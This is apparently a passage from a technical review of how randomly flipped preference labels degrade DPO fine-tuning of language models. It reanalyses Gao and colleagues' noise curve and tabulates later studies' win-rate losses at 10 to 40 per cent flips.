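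The stochastic labeller follows the Bradley-Terry formula with a temperature $\gamma$. It prefers the better answer with probability $\sigma(\Delta/\gamma)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two gold rewards, so a higher $\gamma$ makes its choices more random. The third labeller, the Gaussian one, represents an inaccurate reward model. It adds a normally distributed error with spread $\delta$ to each answer's gold reward, then always picks the answer with the higher total. A larger $\delta$ makes it pick the worse answer more often.

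Neither $\gamma$ nor $\delta$ is a noise rate, so Gao and colleagues drew 1,000 examples from each training set and raised the parameter in steps of 0.01 until the share of wrong labels reached the target. For summaries, $\gamma$ was 0.9 for 20% noise, 3.9 for 40% and 8 for 45%. For 50% they set it to 100, which makes almost every choice a coin toss.

The stochastic labeller makes mistakes more often when the two rewards are close. At 20% noise on summaries, it mislabels 36% of pairs whose rewards are 0.5 apart and about 1% of pairs whose rewards are 4 apart. The random labeller mislabels 20% of pairs regardless of the gap.

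The Gaussian labeller behaves almost exactly like the stochastic one. A normal error with a standard deviation of about $1.7\gamma$ gives nearly the same chance of a mistake at every reward gap as the sigmoid does, and the published values of $\delta$ are 1.6 to 1.8 times $\gamma$ at every noise rate from 5% to 45%. This match requires $\delta$ to be the standard deviation of the error in the *difference* between two scores. The paper's formula applies $\delta$ to each score separately, but then the published settings for the two labellers would not give the same noise rate. In effect, the experiment compares noise that ignores the reward gap with noise that mostly affects pairs with a small gap.

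### The curve

When the noise rate was below 30%, a 10-point increase in noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Gao and colleagues give no figure for noise rates between 30% and 40%. At 45% noise, the trained model still beat the starting model on more than half of the prompts in both tasks, but at 50% it did so on fewer than half. This pattern agrees with the theoretical prediction for random flips, which is a slow decline that steepens towards 50%.

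For the stochastic labeller, the steep end follows from the way $\gamma$ grows. Its labels fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, only with every reward divided by $\gamma$. With unlimited data, DPO would therefore still learn to rank all answers correctly, and the best model would be

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r^*(x,y)/(\gamma\beta)}.$$

So $\gamma$ in effect multiplies $\beta$. On summaries, the product $\gamma\beta$ is 0.45 at 20% noise, 1.95 at 40%, 4 at 45% and 50 at 50%. The pull toward the starting model therefore increases more between 40% and 50% noise than between 0% and 40%.

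This explains why the win rate would fall to 50%, but not why it would fall below that. Gao and colleagues conclude that training on completely random preferences is harmful, which is plausible. With a finite number of random labels, DPO still pushes the model in some direction, and an arbitrary change to a fine-tuned model will more often worsen its text than improve it. The win rate can also fall slightly below 50% without any harm if the two models sometimes give the same answer, because the paper's formula counts a prompt as won only if the trained model's answer scores strictly higher, so equal scores count as losses.

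The flat part of the curve may also overstate how well the models tolerate low noise. If models trained on mostly correct labels beat the starting model nearly every time, their win rates will be similar even when their quality differs. Comparing a model trained at 20% noise directly with the clean-label model would measure that difference, but Gao and colleagues report no such comparison.

At equal noise rates, they found no significant difference between the three labellers, and they concluded that the rate of noise matters but its type doesn't. The result shows that it made little difference whether the errors fell on clear-cut pairs or close calls. It doesn't support the general conclusion, because two of the three labellers are nearly the same and none has a systematic bias, such as a preference for longer answers. Later experiments with systematic errors showed much larger losses in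 some cases.

### From 40% noise to any noise

The experiment stops at 50% noise, so the only ten-point increase that starts at 40% or higher is the one from 40% to 50%. The widely quoted 30 points are the top of the range for that step. Over that step, the labels lose the last of their information, so the model loses whatever benefit preference training still gave it.

The win rate can't fall by 30 points with every 10-point increase in noise. It can't start above 100%, and it should end near 50% when the labels are random, so it can fall by at most about 50 points in total. Over the five increases from 0% to 50% noise, that is an average of at most about 10 points per increase. If one increase lowers the win rate by 20 to 30 points, only about 20 to 30 points remain for the other four combined.

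The abstract leaves out this condition and gives the 30-point drop as an example of how sensitive performance "can be". Since it also puts real noise rates at 20% to 40%, a reader could easily conclude that a dataset with 30% noise yields a model 30 points worse than one with 20%. In the experiment, that increase in noise lowered performance by less than 10 points.

Later papers have repeated the figure in this form. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) motivates a corrected version of DPO by citing Gao and colleagues for the claim that a 10% increase in flipping can cause a 30% decrease in performance. This wording omits the condition and changes percentage points to per cent. The paper's own results for plain DPO don't show a fixed ratio between noise and lost performance. When flips depended on features of the pair, the first 10% of noise lowered a 1-billion-parameter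 model's win rate by 7 points on one dataset and 53 on another.

A similar claim about low noise rates comes from Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), who propose a corrected loss called ROPO in *Robust Preference Optimization with Provable Noise Tolerance for LLMs*. They write that plain DPO's performance "decreases greatly under even 10% noisy labels". They base this on their own experiments, where it holds for one of the two datasets in their main results. On Reddit summaries, flipping 10% of the labels lowered DPO's win rate against the starting model from 73.2% to 58.6%, but on assistant dialogues the win rate rose from 58.3% to 62.5%. Gao and colleagues' steep drop occurs at high noise rates, so it doesn't support this claim.

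The 30-point figure applies to very bad data. If nearly half the labels are wrong, a modest further increase in errors can eliminate the benefit of preference training, and a modest clean-up can restore much of it. For a developer whose labels are 20% wrong, the relevant result is the smaller one, a drop of under 10 points in win rate for ten more points of noise. Both figures measure changes in how often a small model beats its own earlier version, not a loss of general ability.

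### A larger β and more dropout

Gao and colleagues also tried two standard ways to keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. One was a larger $\beta$, which keeps the trained model closer to the reference model. The other was a higher dropout rate. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step, which makes it harder for the model to memorise individual examples.

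Neither helped. A larger $\beta$ generally failed to reduce the harm from noise, and on summaries with random or stochastic noise it sometimes lowered the win rate further. Higher dropout rates did significant damage. (Discarding the pairs on which the gold reward model was least confident did help, except against random flips.)

The result for $\beta$ is less surprising given that label noise already acts much like an increase in $\beta$, so raising $\beta$ adds more of the same restraint. A larger $\beta$ also doesn't remove the incentive to memorise a flipped label. Gao and colleagues also started from 0.5, five times the common setting of 0.1. The theory suggests that with this much data, lowering $\beta$ might work better than raising it.

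The dropout result is weak evidence that memorising flipped labels was not the main cause of the drop in win rate. If it had been, making memorisation harder should have recovered some of the win rate, at least at high noise. But more dropout also hampers learning from correct labels, which could have hidden a gain from reduced memorisation. Memorisation could matter more with fewer pairs or several passes over the same data.

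### One model family and one judge

All these results come from one policy model, T5-Large, which has 770 million parameters. That was small even in 2024, and current models that go through preference training are usually at least several times larger. Gao and colleagues expect the same pattern in other Transformer language models and with other training methods, including PPO, because these methods optimise essentially the same objective, but they note that nobody had yet verified this. The shared objective is a weaker argument for PPO than for DPO's close relatives, since PPO uses the labels only through a reward model, which may smooth out some of the errors before they reach the language model.

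Using one reward model as both labeller and judge is harder to assess. It gives a precise noise rate and a judge that always agrees with the correct labels, which is why the experiment can produce a clean curve. But it also means that DPO on noise-free labels trains the model on the same preferences used to evaluate it. If the gold reward model has a quirk, such as favouring a certain phrasing, the trained model can learn the quirk and win prompts with it. A human judge might not count those wins, in which case the win rate at low noise would be lower, and so would the total loss between low noise and 50%. The experiment measures how well DPO recovers one model's preferences from corrupted labels, but not how much of that recovery people would notice.

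The answer pairs are also unusual because both answers come from the same small model and differ only through random sampling. Many public datasets instead compare answers from different models, or a model's answer with a person's. Pairs from one model probably contain more close calls. They also resemble the text the model produces when tested, which makes their labels more useful than labels on another model's answers.

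Some outside evidence supports the flat part of the curve. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) tested plain DPO with randomly flipped labels on a planning dataset called Plasma Plan. DPO's win rate against PaLM 2-L, a large Google model, was 83.0% with 10% of labels flipped, 81.5% with 20% and 79.6% with 30%, so each additional ten points of noise lowered it by no more than 2 points. Liang and colleagues measured a drop of almost 15 points on summaries with only 10% injected flips, which doesn't fit that pattern, even though summarization was one of the two tasks Gao and colleagues used.

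## Later measurements of DPO's loss at 10 to 40 per cent flipped labels

Gao and colleagues measured their curve on a model with 770 million parameters. Other teams have since trained plain DPO on randomly flipped labels with models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and most of the drops in win rate they measured are well below the often quoted 30 points. Flipping 20% of the labels usually lowered the win rate by 1 to 8 points, and flipping 40% lowered it by 4 to 13. The exception is Llama 2 on Reddit summaries, which lost 14 points at 20% and 22 points at 40%.

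These teams ran plain DPO as a baseline for their own corrected losses, so they had little reason to tune it for noisy data. They also flipped labels in public datasets that already contained errors, so the share of wrong labels was higher than the flip rate, unlike in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

### Models, data and judges

Nishimori and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets, Anthropic HH and UltraFeedback. Anthropic HH consists of dialogues in which people picked the better of two answers. UltraFeedback contains answers from several language models, and GPT-4's ratings determine the better answer in each pair. They first fine-tuned the model on the chosen answers, then ran DPO for one pass over the data at $\beta = 0.1$. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the model's answer or a reference answer was more helpful on 1,024 test examples. They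 sampled the model's answers with ten random seeds.

In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu measured the loss more directly by comparing the answers of the model trained on flipped labels with those of the clean-label model, so a 50% win rate means no loss. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B, an Alibaba model, on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, with three seeds at every flip rate. Their main results come from two epochs at $\beta = 0.01$ with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. Both models answered 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and the team used an open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, to pick the better answers. The training recipe and evaluation code come from *PLC-DPO* (2026), in which Cho and colleagues propose a correction that estimates whether each pair is clean, flipped or tied.

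*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), another version of the paper that reported a drop of almost 15 points on summaries at 10% flips, adds six more curves. The team trained Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B on each of three datasets, which were UltraFeedback, a second set of assistant answers called Alpaca Comparison, and the Reddit summaries (TL;DR). GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with those of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, on the first two datasets, and with the dataset's chosen answers on summaries.

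In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied safety instead of helpfulness. They trained Pythia 2.8B, an open research model, for one epoch at $\beta = 0.1$ on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, in which the label marks the safer answer. GPT-4.1 mini judged whether the trained model's answer was safer than the dataset's chosen answer.

The table gives plain DPO's win rate, in per cent, at each injected flip rate. The opponent differs between rows, so only the change in win rate along a row shows the loss from flipped labels.

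| Study | Model | Data | Opponent | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nishimori and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | Anthropic HH | reference answer | 84.5 | – | 81.8 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| Nishimori and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | UltraFeedback | reference answer | 60.3 | – | 58.3 | 57.0 | 55.5 |
| Luo and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B | UltraFeedback | clean-label model | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 | – |
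| Liang and colleagues | Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | text-davinci-003 | 90.6 | – | 86.2 | – | 82.7 |
| Liang and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Alpaca Comparison | text-davinci-003 | 69.8 | – | 68.3 | – | 65.8 |
| Liang and colleagues | Mistral 7B | TL;DR | chosen answer | 63.0 | – | 56.8 | – | 49.6 |
| Liang and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | UltraFeedback | text-davinci-003 | 60.5 | – | 56.2 | – | 54.0 |
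| Liang and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Alpaca Comparison | text-davinci-003 | 51.1 | – | 46.1 | – | 44.7 |
| Liang and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | TL;DR | chosen answer | 56.8 | – | 42.4 | – | 35.2 |
| Liu and colleagues | Pythia 2.8B | PKU-SafeRLHF | chosen answer | 44.2 | 45.1 | 43.2 | 41.8 | – |

At 20% flips, the ten losses range from 1.1 to 14.4 points, with a median of 4.4. Eight of the ten rows also have a measurement at 40%, where losses range from 4.0 to 21.6 points, with a median of 6.4. Six of the ten rows come from one team, so the medians depend heavily on that team's set-up.

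### Which of the small losses are real

Losses of two or three points are close to what chance can produce. In Nishimori and colleagues' experiment, the win rate varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.5 points, but the average over ten seeds is accurate to about half a point. The losses at 20% flips, 2.7 points on Anthropic HH and 2.0 on UltraFeedback, are well outside that margin, while the further 0.3 points lost on Anthropic HH between 20% and 30% are within it. The seeds only vary how the model samples its answers, so a second training run on the same data could differ by more.

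Liang and colleagues report one figure for each setting. They tested the models for the two assistant datasets on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, where a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Mistral's loss of 1.5 points on Alpaca Comparison at 20% flips could therefore be due to chance. However, all six settings show a loss, and it is always larger at 40% flips than at 20%, which would rarely happen by chance.

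The Mistral result on UltraFeedback is also hard to interpret, because the 90.6% win rate without flips is the published score of Zephyr 7B β, which other developers trained from the same fine-tuned starting point. Some of the drop to 86.2% may come from differences between the two training recipes. Between 20% and 40% flips, where the same team trained both models, the win rate fell by 3.5 points.

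### Against the clean-label model

Luo and colleagues found larger losses than Nishimori and colleagues did, and variation between training seeds doesn't explain them. At 10% flips, their model lost 4.1 points, with a standard deviation of about 1 point between seeds. At 30%, the clean-label model won almost two-thirds of the contests.

They also tested the models after one epoch and measured reward accuracy on held-out pairs with unflipped labels. Both win rates in the next table are against the clean-label model after two epochs.

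| Flip rate | Win rate, one epoch | Win rate, two epochs | Reward accuracy, one epoch | Reward accuracy, two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.8 | 50.0 | 64.7 | 66.7 |
| 10% | 33.6 | 45.9 | 65.5 | 65.5 |
| 20% | 30.1 | 41.7 | 65.7 | 64.8 |
| 30% | 26.4 | 34.5 | 65.9 | 65.3 |

Training for one epoch on clean labels gave a win rate of 37.8%, between the win rates for two epochs with 20% and 30% of labels flipped. In this set-up, flipping about a quarter of the labels lowered the win rate as much as leaving out the second epoch.

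Reward accuracy barely reflected the damage from flipped labels, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would have concluded that 30% flips were nearly harmless. After two epochs, accuracy was 1.4 points lower at 30% flips than at 0%, while the win rate was 15.5 points lower. After one epoch, accuracy was slightly higher at 30% flips than at 0%.

This gap fits the theory that random flips mostly shrink reward differences without reversing them. Smaller differences leave reward accuracy unchanged but can lower the win rate, because the trained model stays closer to the reference model.

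The same team separated the two effects in a simulation. They fitted a logistic regression, which is DPO without the language model, to pairs described by 10 or 50 numerical features whose true weights they knew. They measured error as the distance between the fitted and true weights, divided by the length of the true weights. The error was 0.16 without flips, and 0.36, 0.56, 0.73 and 0.87 at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% flips. Multiplying the true weights by $1-2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate, would alone produce errors of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so most of the error comes from the fitted weights being too small.

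Flipping labels had less effect on the direction of the fitted weights, which determines every ranking. The direction was off by an average of 22 degrees across the four flip rates, compared with 9 degrees for correct labels. These averages cover 12 combinations of sample size, number of features and strength of preference, with 100 repetitions each. A language model is far from a linear fit, so the simulation supports the explanation but does not prove that it holds for Qwen.

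### The large losses on summaries

Both models that Liang and colleagues tested lost the most on Reddit summaries. With 40% of labels flipped, Mistral lost 13.4 points and Llama 2 lost 21.6 on the summaries, while neither lost more than 8 points on either of the two assistant datasets. Liang and colleagues suggest that summarisation is more sensitive to noise because it is a more objective task than dialogue.

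Part of Llama 2's loss at 20% flips, however, comes from comparing models after different amounts of training. Liang and colleagues trained for up to three epochs, and their scores for each epoch show that the 42.4% in the table was measured after the first. The 56.8% without flips is presumably from the third epoch, since the model scored 49.0% after the first and 53.6% after the second. If both models are compared after one epoch, the loss is 6.6 points instead of 14.4.

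More training widens the gap. By the third epoch, the model with 20% flips had fallen from 42.4% to 39.2%, and if the clean figure comes from that epoch, the loss had grown to 17.6 points. With 20% flips, Mistral also fell on summaries, from 56.8% after the first epoch to 48.6% after the third. The loss from the same flipped labels therefore depends on when the developer stops training, and picking the best epoch on reliable test data avoids some of it.

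Luo and colleagues saw no such deterioration over two epochs. The second epoch raised their models' win rate at every flip rate, though the gain fell from about 12 points without flips to 8 points at 30%.

### A small loss that was most of the gain

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, Pythia's win rate rose by 0.8 points with 10% of labels flipped and fell by only 2.4 points with 30% flipped. The test set has 2,989 pairs, so each win rate has a standard error of about 0.9 points, and even the fall at 30% is barely distinguishable from chance. Liu and colleagues still call plain DPO "highly sensitive to flipped labels", a description that their other measurements support better than the win rate does.

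They also measured the attack success rate, the share of test prompts to which a model gives an unsafe answer. Two safety classifiers, MD-Judge and NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard, classified the answers to 798 prompts. The table includes Pythia before preference training, both as the pretrained model and after supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers.

| Measure | Pretrained | After SFT | DPO, 0% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
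|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 40.2 | 41.1 | 44.2 | 45.1 | 43.2 | 41.8 |
| Unsafe answers, MD-Judge | 73.3 | 71.3 | 57.1 | 60.8 | 66.3 | 69.1 |
| Unsafe answers, Nemotron | 26.9 | 26.3 | 19.2 | 17.4 | 23.9 | 25.2 |

The classifiers set very different thresholds for an unsafe answer, but their results show the same overall trend. At 10% flips, one shows a rise in unsafe answers and the other a fall, and neither change is clearly larger than chance. At 30%, unsafe answers had risen by 12 points according to MD-Judge and by 6 according to Nemotron, and both increases are too large to be explained by the choice of prompts.

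The loss looks small in percentage points because DPO gained little on this model even with clean labels. Clean-label DPO raised the win rate by 3.2 points over the fine-tuned model. Flipping 30% of the labels removed 76% of that gain and, according to both classifiers, 84% of the reduction in unsafe answers. When the gains are measured from the pretrained model instead, the flips removed 60% of the gain in win rate and about three quarters of the gain in safety.

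Liu and colleagues ran this flip test on Pythia, the model that was hardest to improve. With unflipped labels, their DPO recipe raised Llama 3.2 3B's win rate from 44.9% for the pretrained model to 73.7%. Llama's win rate could therefore fall much further, so Pythia's 2.4-point drop is a poor guide to how 30% flips would affect Llama.

### IPO, a close relative of DPO

Two of the teams also tested identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one. IPO's loss on a pair is lowest at a fixed margin, so it pushes the model less than DPO's loss does to keep fitting a single flipped pair. One might therefore expect IPO to tolerate flips better.

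The results don't consistently support that. With 40% of labels flipped, IPO lost less than DPO in three of Liang and colleagues' six settings and more in the other three. The contrast is sharpest on summaries. With Llama 2, IPO's win rate fell 2.6 points, from 54.2% to 51.6%, while DPO's fell 21.6 points. With Mistral, IPO's fell 16.8 points, from 62.0% to 45.2%, while DPO's fell 13.4 points.

Across all six settings, the average loss was 7.3 points for IPO and 9.9 for DPO, but Llama 2 on summaries accounts for the whole difference. Without that setting, IPO lost 8.3 points on average and DPO 7.6. Pythia adds little to the comparison because its win rate with 30% of labels flipped fell by 3.0 points under IPO and 2.4 under DPO.

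### A steady decline up to 40%

Every row of the main table ends lower than it starts, and the only increase between neighbouring flip rates is Pythia's 0.8 points at 10%. Gao and colleagues found a loss of less than ten points for every ten points of noise below 30% noise. The later results also stay within that limit, except for the drop on summaries that Liang and colleagues reported in the other version of their paper.

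No sudden collapse appears by 40% either, but most of the curves don't show the steepening that the theory predicts. In five of the eight rows with figures at 0%, 20% and 40%, the first 20 points of flips caused a larger loss than the second 20. Llama 2 on Alpaca Comparison, for example, lost 5.0 points and then 1.4. Luo and colleagues' curve does steepen, with losses of 4.1, 4.2 and 7.2 points for successive 10-point increases in flips. None of these experiments goes beyond 40%, so they can't confirm or rule out the steep drop that Gao and colleagues found between 40% and 50%.

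The direction of the loss is much better established than its size, even on a single dataset. When three teams flipped 20% of the labels in UltraFeedback, Llama 3.2 3B lost 2.0 points, Mistral and Llama 2 each lost 4.4, and Qwen2.5 1.5B lost 8.3. With 30% flipped, Nishimori and colleagues measured a loss of 3.3 points and Luo and colleagues a loss of 15.5, although both teams had almost the same number of training pairs from this dataset.

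## Why the measured losses differ between studies

Nishimori and colleagues measured a 3.3-point loss on UltraFeedback, while Luo and colleagues measured a 15.5-point loss at the same flip rate. Their experiments used different opponents, training recipes and judges, each of which can change the measured loss even when the share of wrong labels stays the same. The opponent contributes very little to this gap, and the judge and the state of training probably contribute most.

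### Converting to a common opponent

The same damage moves a win rate less when the opponent is weak, and log-odds remove this compression. If the judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the log-odds of a win rate equal the difference in strength between the model and its opponent. Subtracting two of them cancels the opponent and leaves the win rate that the model trained on flipped labels would have against the clean-label model:

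$$w_{\text{head-to-head}} = \sigma\left(\log\frac{w_1}{1-w_1} - \log\frac{w_0}{1-w_0}\right),$$

where $w_0$ is the clean-label model's win rate against the original opponent and $w_1$ is the win rate after training on flipped labels. On Anthropic HH, 40% flips lowered the win rate from 84.5% to 79.6%. The log-odds are 1.70 and 1.36, and a difference of −0.33 corresponds to a head-to-head win rate of 42%.

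| Model and data | Flip rate | Win rate, clean labels | Win rate, flipped labels | Head to head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, Anthropic HH | 30% | 84.5 | 81.5 | 44.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Anthropic HH | 40% | 84.5 | 79.6 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, UltraFeedback | 30% | 60.3 | 57.0 | 46.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 60.3 | 55.5 | 45.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, UltraFeedback | 20% | 60.5 | 56.2 | 45.6 |
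| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 20% | 90.6 | 86.2 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, UltraFeedback | 30% | – | – | 34.5 (measured) |

The conversion raises Mistral's loss from about 4 points against a weak opponent to almost 11, though part of that loss may come from its clean baseline, which other developers trained. It barely changes the loss for Llama 3.2 on UltraFeedback, because a win rate of 60% is too close to 50% for much compression. At 30% flips, that loss goes from 3.3 points to 3.4, so the 12-point gap to Qwen remains. Even at 40% flips, Llama 3.2 would win 42% or 45% of its contests with the clean-label model, compared with Qwen's 34.5% at 30% flips, which leaves 7 to 11 points unexplained.

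The Bradley-Terry assumption could account for some of this. Two models trained from the same start on nearly the same data tend to give similar answers, so the gap between their rewards varies less from prompt to prompt than the gap between a model's reward and that of an unrelated reference answer. A small but consistent decline in quality therefore determines the winner of more comparisons. If the reward gaps are normally distributed and have half the standard deviation between the related models, the drop in win rate from 60.3% to 57.0% would correspond to a head-to-head win rate of 43% instead of 47%.

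The gain from clean labels also limits how much flipped labels can take away, so the same proportional damage can produce a larger measured loss where that gain is larger. In *PLC-DPO*, the fine-tuned starting model beat the DPO model on 35% of UltraFeedback prompts for Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, but on only 16% for Qwen2.5 7B. If flips removed a third of the gain in log-odds from each, the win rate against the clean-label model would be 5 points below 50% for Phi-2 and 13 points below for Qwen.

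Some papers measure win rate against plain DPO trained on the same flipped labels. Plain DPO then scores 50% at every flip rate by construction, and any method that degrades more slowly appears to improve as the labels get worse. *PLC-DPO* reports one such test, with Qwen2.5 7B trained on the Nectar dataset. The win rate of the corrected loss ROPO rose from 25.9% without flips to 69.3% with 30% flips. Much of that rise could come from DPO's decline, but these win rates can't distinguish that from an improvement in ROPO.

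### Adding flips to labels that are already wrong

An injected flip corrupts a correct label and repairs a wrong one. If a share $e$ of the labels is wrong beforehand and the experimenter flips a random share $\rho$, the share of wrong labels afterwards is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = e(1-\rho) + (1-e)\rho = e + \rho(1-2e).$$

With 25% already wrong and 30% flipped, the total is 40%. Doubling the formula and subtracting it from one gives

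$$1 - 2\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = (1-2e)(1-2\rho),$$

so the signal factors multiply as they do for two rounds of random flips, here to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. That holds even if the earlier errors follow a pattern, as long as the injected flips are random.

| Injected flips | Total, 0% already wrong | Total, 10% already wrong | Total, 25% already wrong | Total, 40% already wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
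| 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 30% | 42% |
| 20% | 20% | 26% | 35% | 44% |
| 30% | 30% | 34% | 40% | 46% |
| 40% | 40% | 42% | 45% | 48% |

Pre-existing noise can make the measured loss larger or smaller. It brings the experiment closer to the steep part of the curve, but each injected flip then adds fewer wrong labels. The majority-vote calculation shows both effects. With 101 labels per preference, 30% injected flips do not lower accuracy if the original labels are clean, but lower it by 5 points if 25% of the original labels are wrong. With 5 labels, the same flips lower accuracy by 21 points if the original labels are clean and by 19 if 25% are wrong.

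A baseline of "0% noise" is clean only when the labels come from the judge's own preferences, as with the gold reward model that Gao and colleagues used. In other studies, it means only that the experimenter added no noise. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) states that the labels in its "noiseless" condition, which language models produced for a resource-allocation task, were already very noisy.

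Which labels count as pre-existing noise also depends on the judge. According to *PLC-DPO*, the reward model that judged Qwen's answers disagrees with 22.9% of UltraFeedback's labels. If that model's preferences are taken as correct, Luo and colleagues' curve runs from 23% wrong labels to 39%, not from 0% to 30%. Nishimori and colleagues' judge, GPT-4o-mini, may agree with the labels more often because a related model, GPT-4, produced them. The two teams could therefore have started from different noise rates on the same dataset.

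### How far training had progressed

Skipping the second epoch hurt Luo and colleagues' model about as much as flipping a quarter of the labels. The DPO gradient may explain this. Early in training, while every pair has a weight of about 0.5, flipping a fraction $\rho$ of the labels multiplies the average gradient by $1-2\rho$. With 25% of labels flipped, two epochs should therefore move the model about as far as one clean epoch. Multiplying the number of epochs by $1-2\rho$ gives an effective number of clean epochs for each of their eight settings.

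| Effective clean epochs | Actual training | Win rate against clean-label model |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | two epochs, 0% flips | 50.0 |
| 1.6 | two epochs, 10% flips | 45.9 |
| 1.2 | two epochs, 20% flips | 41.7 |
| 1.0 | one epoch, 0% flips | 37.8 |
| 0.8 | two epochs, 30% flips | 34.5 |
| 0.8 | one epoch, 10% flips | 33.6 |
| 0.6 | one epoch, 20% flips | 30.1 |
| 0.4 | one epoch, 30% flips | 26.4 |

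The eight results lie close to a single curve, and the two settings with 0.8 effective epochs differ by less than a point. In this experiment, flipped labels seem to have slowed learning more than they taught the model wrong preferences. A developer could have recovered much of the loss by training longer, at least until memorisation set in.

The one-epoch comparison, however, depends on the learning-rate schedule. The team's recipe raises the learning rate for the first 10% of training, then lowers it along a cosine curve. A separate one-epoch run completes that decline, and its learning rate summed over all steps is half the two-epoch total. A checkpoint from the middle of a two-epoch run has already reached 78% of that total, and its learning rate is still at 59% of the peak. One epoch can therefore mean quite different amounts of training.

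If the model had memorised many flipped labels, its reward accuracy should have fallen steeply. Nishimori and colleagues found such a fall in a separate test, where they trained a small image network with DPO's logistic loss to score handwritten digits, using 10,000 pairs for 100 epochs. Accuracy fell from 89.8% without flips to 80.8%, 73.9%, 66.2% and 58.3% at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% flips. At flip rate $\rho$, a model that judged each new pair by copying one stored label would keep a fraction $1-2\rho$ of its lead over chance, which gives 81.8%, 73.9%, 65.9% and 58.0%. The measured accuracies are close enough to these to suggest memorisation. Another loss function reached 82.2% at 30% flips, so the data still contained the right ranking.

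By the same rule, Qwen's accuracy after two epochs would have dropped from 66.7% with clean labels to 56.7% with 30% of labels flipped, but it only dropped to 65.3%. The second epoch raised accuracy by 2 points with clean labels but lowered it by 0.9 points at 20% flips and 0.6 points at 30%, which is a slight sign of memorisation.

Studies of other networks differ on when memorisation begins. In the usual order, described in *On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks* (2023), the error on correctly labelled examples falls first while the error on mislabelled ones rises. The network later fits the wrong labels and gets worse on new data, which is the argument for stopping early. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found the reverse on arithmetic tasks, where networks fitted wrong labels before correct ones, and saw a similar order on handwritten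 digits. It attributes this to the larger training signal per example that wrong labels can produce when every update uses the whole dataset. DPO also gives flipped pairs more weight, but only after the model has learned to rank the two responses the other way.

Longer training can also harm the model for reasons unrelated to wrong labels. In experiments on Anthropic HH, *PLC-DPO* found that all the methods it compared eventually deteriorated. It attributes this to old answers in the dataset that were worse than what the starting model could write. Comparing checkpoints from runs with clean labels and runs with flipped labels separates this effect from memorisation.

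Training length explains only a small part of the gap between Llama 3.2 and Qwen. Nishimori and colleagues trained for one epoch. With 30% of preference labels flipped, Qwen's one-epoch scores convert to a head-to-head win rate of 37%, so its loss would be 13 points instead of 15.5, still far above Llama's 3.4.

### β, learning rate and dataset size

Epochs are a crude measure of training, because the learning rate and $\beta$ also determine how far training progresses. Both teams trained for about 620 updates, but Nishimori and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, while Luo and colleagues used $\beta = 0.01$ and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. A rate of $10^{-5}$ is low for LoRA, which usually needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning.

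To produce a margin of 2, the log-probabilities of two answers must move apart by 200 with $\beta = 0.01$, but only by 20 with $\beta = 0.1$. Qwen's margins therefore probably stayed small, which would keep the weights near 0.5 and explain why the effective-epoch calculation works so well. A model that has already learned most of what it can from the pairs loses less when the training signal weakens. Llama 3.2 may have been closer to that point, but confirming this would require win rates from several stages of its training.

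This also qualifies the theoretical advantage of a low $\beta$. The best model for a low $\beta$ tolerates many flipped labels, but a short training run may stop well before reaching it.

Experiments that vary $\beta$ on noisy labels give conflicting results. Gao and colleagues generally gained nothing from raising it above 0.5. In *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026), where a model judged its own answers to create the pairs, DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ solved 5.06% of problems on the first attempt. The best configuration, with $\beta = 5$, solved 13.56%, which was still less than supervised fine-tuning. The self-judged labels may have been close to random. With such labels, staying near the starting model is safest, so a large $\beta$ prevents harm but doesn't help the model learn.

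$\beta$ seems to matter much less when labels are correct. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) trained on 283,000 paraphrase-detection examples, always with the correct label as the chosen answer, and found only modest differences between values of $\beta$ and between learning rates. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with the self-judged pairs, but settings tuned on clean labels may well work poorly on noisy ones. If a study reuses those settings at every flip rate, the loss it measures includes any loss caused by not retuning.

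Dataset size matters because randomly flipping a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels multiplies the number needed by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. For close calls, 20,000 pairs with 30% random flips carry about as much information as 3,200 clean ones. At the same flip rate, Gao and colleagues' roughly 370,000 summary pairs would still be equivalent to about 59,000 clean ones. Im and Li's simulations confirmed the benefit of more data, but only for ranking accuracy.

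### The judge and the random seed

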